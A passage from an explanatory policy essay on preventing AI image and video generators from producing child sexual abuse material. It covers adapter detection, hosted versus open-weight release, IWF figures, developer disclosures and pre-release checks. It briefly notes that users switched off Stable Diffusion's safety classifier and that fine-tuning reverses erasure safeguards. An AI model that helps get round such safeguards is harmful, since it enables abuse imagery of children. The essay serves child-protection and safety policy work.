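### Screening on hosting platforms

*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that moderators on hosting platforms rely mainly on uploaders' descriptions, tags and sample images. These can be wrong or missing. Africa and colleagues collected data on 63,288 adaptors from one large platform and found detailed training records for only 21%. For another 45%, the records gave little more than the base model and the length of training.

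Platforms mostly remove harmful models after someone flags them, according to Kale and colleagues, though some report blocking uploads that match a hash list of known CSAM models. Thorn (2025) recommends that platforms vet models before hosting them. Platforms could use the two detection methods to vet new models, which a hash list can't identify.

A platform could sensibly check the hash list first, then the weights, and run the slower Gaussian probing only on adaptors that look suspicious. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of legal adaptors and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only about 10 of every 100,000 legal adaptors. In practice some mistakes would be related, so the number would be higher. Acting only when both detectors flag an adaptor would also let through any CSAM adaptor that either one missed. A platform whose priority is catching every CSAM adaptor should act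 when either detector flags one, and accept more false alarms.

Qiu and colleagues' own method is designed to identify a concept that the uploader hasn't disclosed. It first searches for prompts that fit the adaptor's weights, which requires no images, and then generates images from a shortlist to confirm the result. That final step makes the method unsuitable for suspected CSAM, but it could help platforms find other prohibited models, such as undisclosed models of real people.

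Suriyakumar and colleagues write that some organisations may start using Gaussian probing in partnership with Thorn. No platform seems to have published results yet, so the false-alarm rate in everyday use is unknown.

### Why base models are harder to check

Both methods look for adaptors that someone has deliberately specialised. Neither can show whether a base model was trained on a few abuse images or certify that a model is clean.

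An adaptor contains only the changes that its maker's training produced, so the detector can analyze them separately from the rest of the model. The same separation isn't possible for a base model, because nobody has a version trained on the same data without the abuse images. There are also too few base models to train a classifier on, and nobody knows for certain which are contaminated. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether the problem can be solved.

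The traces would also be far fainter. Africa and colleagues trained 270 adaptors on mixtures of children's and adults' faces, with children in 10% to 90% of the pictures. The detector's score for "child" rose steadily with the share of children. The share of suspect links in LAION-5B was about 260,000 times smaller than the 10% minimum in that experiment.

Existing ways to find out whether a model trained on a particular picture don't help either. Kale and colleagues point out that current extraction techniques would require prompting the model for CSAM, and call for ones that don't. They also suggest looking for the parts of a network that combine children with sexual content. This might reveal whether a model can compose abuse images, but not whether it trained on any.

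Researchers could first test a detector for base models on small image generators, some trained on images of a rare, harmless subject and some not. Until a detector passes such a test, a developer's records of its training data and how it was screened are better evidence about a base model than anything an outsider can learn from its weights.

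## When should a developer release open weights?

A developer can't recall copies of a model's weights after publishing them. If it instead runs the model only on its own servers, it can still add filters, replace the model or shut it down.

People who download the weights also control the software around the model. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier meant to block sexual pictures. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, users could easily switch the classifier off, and nobody can effectively enforce a licence on private computers. Anyone can also retrain the model cheaply, which can undo safeguards built into the weights.

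Releasing the weights also has benefits, because people can adapt the model without asking the developer and outsiders can study it. Access to Stable Diffusion's weights allowed researchers to test the model for memorised pictures, try out erasure methods on it and learn to recognise adaptors that make it generate abuse images.

### What a safeguard has to withstand

Creţu and colleagues express the difference between hosted and open models as a condition on time. A model counts as secure against a particular way of misusing it if

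$$t_1 + t_2\,Q \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time it takes to adapt the model, $t_2$ the time to make and check one picture, $Q$ the number of attempts needed for a high chance of success, and $t_{\max}$ how long the developer wants misuse to take.

Users of a hosted service normally can't adapt the model, so the developer has to make $Q$ very large. The developer can also block prompts and close accounts before anyone reaches that point. If the service lets customers fine-tune the model, the developer loses part of this advantage but can still inspect the pictures they upload.

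Users can adapt an open-weight model however they choose, and $Q$ then depends on the adapted version, which the developer never tested. Adaptation usually takes less than an hour. Creţu and colleagues conclude that a defence for open weights should raise $t_1$ until adapting the model takes about as much effort as training one from scratch. Published defences seem to fall far short of this. One erasure method cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse* withstood 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content, whereas training early Stable Diffusion took hundreds of thousands.

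In 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 but kept the model on its own servers, filtered its training data, blocked prompts and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* found no evidence that anyone had used the model on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people. Stable Diffusion's weights came out the same year, and within months whole communities were using models derived from it to make such images. Hosting doesn't explain all of the difference, because OpenAI had also filtered its data more strictly.

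A hosted model is safer only if the company uses its controls. In late December 2025, people used the image editor in xAI's Grok, a hosted service, to make up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. xAI could have stopped this at any time by switching the feature off, which the publisher of an open model can't do.

### How much abuse material are people generating?

The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as criminal in the first half of 2026, according to the news report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). That is 40% more than the total for all of 2025, which *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives as 4,512. The monthly average rose 2.8-fold, from 376 to about 1,050.

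The longer trend is less regular. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, 8,029 of them from 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, including only 13 videos. Still images seem to have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising again, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The 2026 figure covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

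These swings may partly reflect how the images are counted, because the IWF notes that its totals depend on where its analysts search and what the public reports. In 2025, AI-generated images were still only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images counted in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Thorn found a similar share of photorealistic AI images in samples from offender communities in 2023 and 2024.

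The published totals aren't broken down by model, so they don't show how many of the images came from open-weight models or from models trained on abuse images. The IWF suggests that the spread of open video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos.

Analysts' observations of offenders provide better evidence on open models. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that offenders still prefer open models, and that some forums ban members who use hosted services because the activity could be traced. Kale and colleagues likewise write that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models specialised to produce it, derive from open models.

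This evidence is strongest for committed offenders, who gather in the places that analysts watch and have the most reason to avoid a company's servers. It is weaker for teenagers who use apps to fake pictures of classmates, and such cases are also increasing. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of faked or altered pictures in 2026 by early October, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA. The reports don't show which models were used, and some of the apps may run on open weights.

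### What remains possible at each stage

The later a developer finds abuse images in its training data, the fewer options it has, and it loses options much faster if the model is open.

| When the images are found | Type of release | What the developer can still do | What this achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Hosted or open | Remove and report the images, and keep children and sexual content apart in the data | The known images never affect the model, and producing CSAM by combining concepts becomes harder |
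| After training, before release | Hosted | Retrain, or launch with erasure and filters | Retraining ends the use of the images; erasure and filters only reduce harmful output |
| After training, before release | Open | Retrain, or don't publish | Retraining ends the use of the images; erasure wouldn't survive fine-tuning |
| After release | Hosted | Take the model offline, retrain it and delete the old weights | Ends both the use of the images and access to the old model |
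| After release | Open | Withdraw the official copy, ask platforms to block others and publish a retrained model | Ends the developer's own use and deters some casual users, but private copies remain |

The first steps before training are the same for hosted and open models, but they matter more for open ones. A company that hosts its model can make up for a weak data filter with other controls. Users of an open model can remove most of those controls, so the choice of training data is one of the few safeguards they can't simply switch off.

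The middle stage is probably the hardest for a developer, because it has already paid for the training and nobody outside knows about the problem. Launching a hosted model with erasure and filters could prevent much of the harmful output, but the company would still be profiting from the victims' pictures. Publishing the model's weights would be worse, because users could also undo the safeguards. A developer that knows its model trained on abuse images should retrain it without them before publishing any weights. Retraining is now cheap for a model the size of early Stable Diffusion. The largest generators cost far more to train, but their developers also have far more money.

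After an open release, a retrained successor helps mainly with ordinary users, who may switch if it makes better pictures. Before release, the developer can require people to register to download the weights, as LAION now does for its dataset. The developer could then at least tell those people about a problem found later.

Developers would keep their better options for longer if they ran a model as a hosted service first and published its weights later. *Video Deepfake Abuse* recommends such staged releases so that developers can watch how people misuse a model and repair it. But contamination will go unnoticed during the delay unless somebody looks for it. The Stanford audit came out 16 months after the first Stable Diffusion release, so a six-month trial would probably have ended without any warning. A hash check during the trial could have found the contamination.

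### Should models that can produce CSAM stay unpublished?

Child-safety organisations want developers to release only models that can't produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* quotes Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, calling for companies to build tools that "cannot be abused this way". Thorn wants existing models withdrawn until their developers have added mitigations. It also advises developers to remove CSAM from training data and to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in training, because models can combine the two.

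No general-purpose open model could meet this condition if it is taken literally. Creţu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can add a concept a model has never seen, so a model that can't produce CSAM at release may be able to soon afterwards. The condition would then amount to a ban on open image generators. A weaker version, that the model can't produce CSAM without further training, is more realistic, although in most countries nobody can lawfully test it directly.

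There is some evidence that the weaker version helps. Stability AI filtered sexual content out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2 but not for version 1. *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted 186 derived models tagged as sexual for version 2 on one large platform, and 37,075 for version 1. This 200-fold difference overstates what the filter did. The paper also gives the ratio of sexual to other derived models, which was 0.20 for version 2 and 0.49 for version 1. From these ratios, the number of other models was about

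$$\frac{186}{0.20} = 930 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{37{,}075}{0.49} \approx 75{,}700$$

Version 2 thus had about 80 times fewer ordinary derived models as well. Most of the gap exists because people hardly built on version 2 at all. The filter was one reason, but users also complained that the model was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Those who wanted sexual content could stay with version 1, so the filter may have shifted misuse to version 1 without preventing much of it.

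### Would screening and outside tests be enough?

A less strict view is that developers may publish a model if they can show that they took reasonable precautions. *Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that developers who publish capable video models without filtering or later safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced. Kale and colleagues want laws that require developers to disclose whether they screened their data for CSAM and to assess the risks to children before deployment. They also want vetted institutions to have a secure, lawful way to test models. The IWF has offered to act as an independent auditor at every stage before and after launch.

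These checks cover only the model the developer has, not the versions that users will make from it. Testers can partly correct for this by first fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open text models, to see how much they could help with biological and cyber attacks. Testers of an image generator could do the same with a harmless stand-in for CSAM.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that precautions matter even when unsafe models are already widely available, because obstacles can reduce harm without preventing all of it. It rejects the opposing view, which it calls the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what was already possible. This may be close to zero for a model no better than existing ones.

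A developer can't justify releasing a clearly better model by arguing that offenders already have older ones, because an offender with an old generator still gains from one that makes more realistic pictures, or video. According to the IWF, open models trail the best hosted ones by several months and the gap is narrowing, so each major open release can give offenders new abilities.

### Should weights stay closed?

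Thiel told Hendrix that some of his colleagues think open-source models "should just not be a thing". A company can enforce prompt filters, output checks and account bans, or replace a model, only if it keeps the weights. Keeping them also lets it correct mistakes it discovers years later. Committed offenders avoid hosted services because they fear being traced.

The main drawback of keeping weights closed is that outsiders have to trust the company. A closed model may have trained on abuse images without outsiders knowing, and a company may also leave its controls too weak, as happened with Grok. Closing future models has no effect on the open ones already in circulation. It would also slow research that protects children, since a method for recognising abuse adaptors needs the base model they modify. Companies could give vetted researchers private access to weights, but the companies would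 then choose who may examine the weights.

### Does openness make models safer?

LAION considers an open approach to datasets "the most effective and safe one", because anyone can inspect the data, find mistakes and help correct them. It compares this to open-source software, which improves under constant public scrutiny. LAION's own dataset supports this, since Thiel's team could audit it only because it was public.

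Thiel agrees in part. He told Hendrix that he isn't opposed to open source, though he had expected people to blame it for his findings. He wants policy to focus more on transparency about training data than on strict distribution rules, and he thinks the data behind closed models should be open to public audits too. But he said that a hosted model is easier to patch than "just handing out a raw model to the world". He thought newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved, but their developers disclosed less about the training.

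However, the audit depended on open data, not open weights. A company could let auditors search the training data behind a hosted model, while many developers release weights that offenders can use but keep the data secret, so auditors cannot search it. Public scrutiny also works less well for CSAM than for software bugs because few people have the hash lists or the legal authority to look for it, and the audit came only after the weights had spread. A public dataset with undetected abuse images also gives everyone links to them.

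The LAION case is therefore a good argument for auditable data, but it doesn't settle whether to publish weights, because a developer can make the two decisions separately. A developer who lets qualified auditors examine the data but keeps the weights hosted would preserve most of what made the LAION audit valuable and could still repair the model. This is the better starting point for a new image or video generator. The developer can publish the weights once the audit is finished, if the remaining risk seems acceptable.

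### What developers disclose now

Developers of open models publish too little for outsiders to judge their precautions. *Video Deepfake Abuse* examined the documentation of ten popular open video models and reports that all the developers were contacted but only one replied.

| Precaution | Models for which the developer reported it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from the training data | 2 of 10 |
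| Testing whether the model produces sexual content | 2 of 10 |
| Safety fine-tuning, unlearning or protection against tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Licence that forbids non-consensual intimate images | 5 of 10 |

The most common precaution is a licence condition, which is also the easiest to ignore. Stability AI devotes two sections of its licence to intimate images, but its technical reports on two video models mention neither filtering nor testing for sexual content. Alibaba says in one sentence that it scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered out what was inappropriate. The developers of CogVideoX, the ones who replied, said they had filtered and tested but did not explain how. Nvidia gave the most detail on testing, describing attempts to make its Cosmos model produce sexual content and CSAM. None of the developers reported tests after fine-tuning.

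Some developers may have done more than they published, and the survey covered only documents in English. It also had no separate question on hash matching, the check that would find known abuse images. A filter for sexual content may remove many of these images, but the developer doesn't learn from it that they were there, so nobody reports them.

Black Forest Labs, a German company, gives a fuller account in its model card for FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor whose weights it published in 2025. It filtered sexual content from the data for the first stage of training and worked with the IWF to remove known CSAM from the data for later stages. It then fine-tuned the model to resist abuse and had outsiders test it before release. The company reports that the model resisted abuse better than similar open models, but the card doesn't include the figures needed to check this.

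Stability AI was more precise in 2022, when its model card for Stable Diffusion 2 gave the exact $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ cutoff, so others could work out which LAION images the filter had removed. A developer could publish similar detail about CSAM screening without helping offenders. It could state which bodies supplied its hash lists, the date of the lists, the share of the data it checked and the number of confirmed matches.

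### What hosting platforms promise

Once a developer publishes a model, most people find it through platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai. Companies that signed the Safety by Design principles promised to assess whether their own models can produce CSAM, for example through red teaming or staged release, and to add safeguards before hosting them. They also promised to set clear rules against models uploaded by others that generate CSAM, and to try to host as few of them as possible.

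Civitai is one of the signatories. Hugging Face helped write the guidance, but neither it nor Alibaba is on Thorn's 2024 list of companies that committed to the principles. Hugging Face's own rules ban sexual content involving minors and sexual content made without consent, but according to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, it left some models that broke its rules online for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

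Companies that don't act mainly tell Thorn that they don't know which models are dangerous and that they lack the technology to detect CSAM on a large scale. The first explanation has become less convincing since researchers showed in 2026 that software can recognise adaptors trained on CSAM without generating an image. Thorn also sees a financial obstacle, because platforms earn money by offering models and have to pay to check them. It therefore expects voluntary commitments to fall short and wants legislation. The IWF points out that companies in Britain still have no legal duty to test a model before release or to share the results.

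Small developers may not get access to hash lists, so Thorn suggests that large institutions publish datasets they have already screened, after an independent audit. A hobbyist could then start from clean data without needing screening tools.

### Checks before publishing

The following checks have evidence behind them, though it is stronger for some than for others:

1. Compare all the training data with current hash lists, and repeat the comparison just before release. LAION, Google and Amazon all found known abuse images this way. The second comparison can catch images that analysts have identified since training began.
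2. If the model has already trained on confirmed abuse images, retrain it without them. Only retraining is certain to remove their influence, and fine-tuning often reverses erasure.
3. Keep sexual content out of the training data if the model is meant to depict children. Experiments with legal images show that this reduces sexual output. The evidence that it deters misuse of open models is weaker, and it doesn't stop anyone from adding the content later.
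4. Test the model after fine-tuning as well as before, using lawful stand-ins. Even harmless fine-tuning has made a filtered model less safe, so a test of the original weights alone can mislead.

Other checks are sensible but rest on judgement, because nobody has measured how much abuse they prevent:

1. Run the model as a hosted service first, and use that time to search the data and study attempted misuse. The argument for this is that a hosted model can still be replaced. How long the trial should last is a guess.
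2. Let an independent body examine the data and the tests, with legal permission where the work requires it. An outsider has less reason to overlook a problem, but there is no agreed standard for passing such an audit.
3. Publish what the screening covered and found. This lets others spot gaps and makes false assurances riskier for the company.
4. Choose platforms that check derived models, and give them the file hashes they would need to block the model if the developer later withdrew it.
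5. Compare the model with open ones that already exist. If it would make abuse images noticeably more realistic or easier to produce, the developer needs a much stronger reason to publish it than if it only matches them. How much added risk the benefits can justify is a moral decision, and survivors of abuse should have a say in it.
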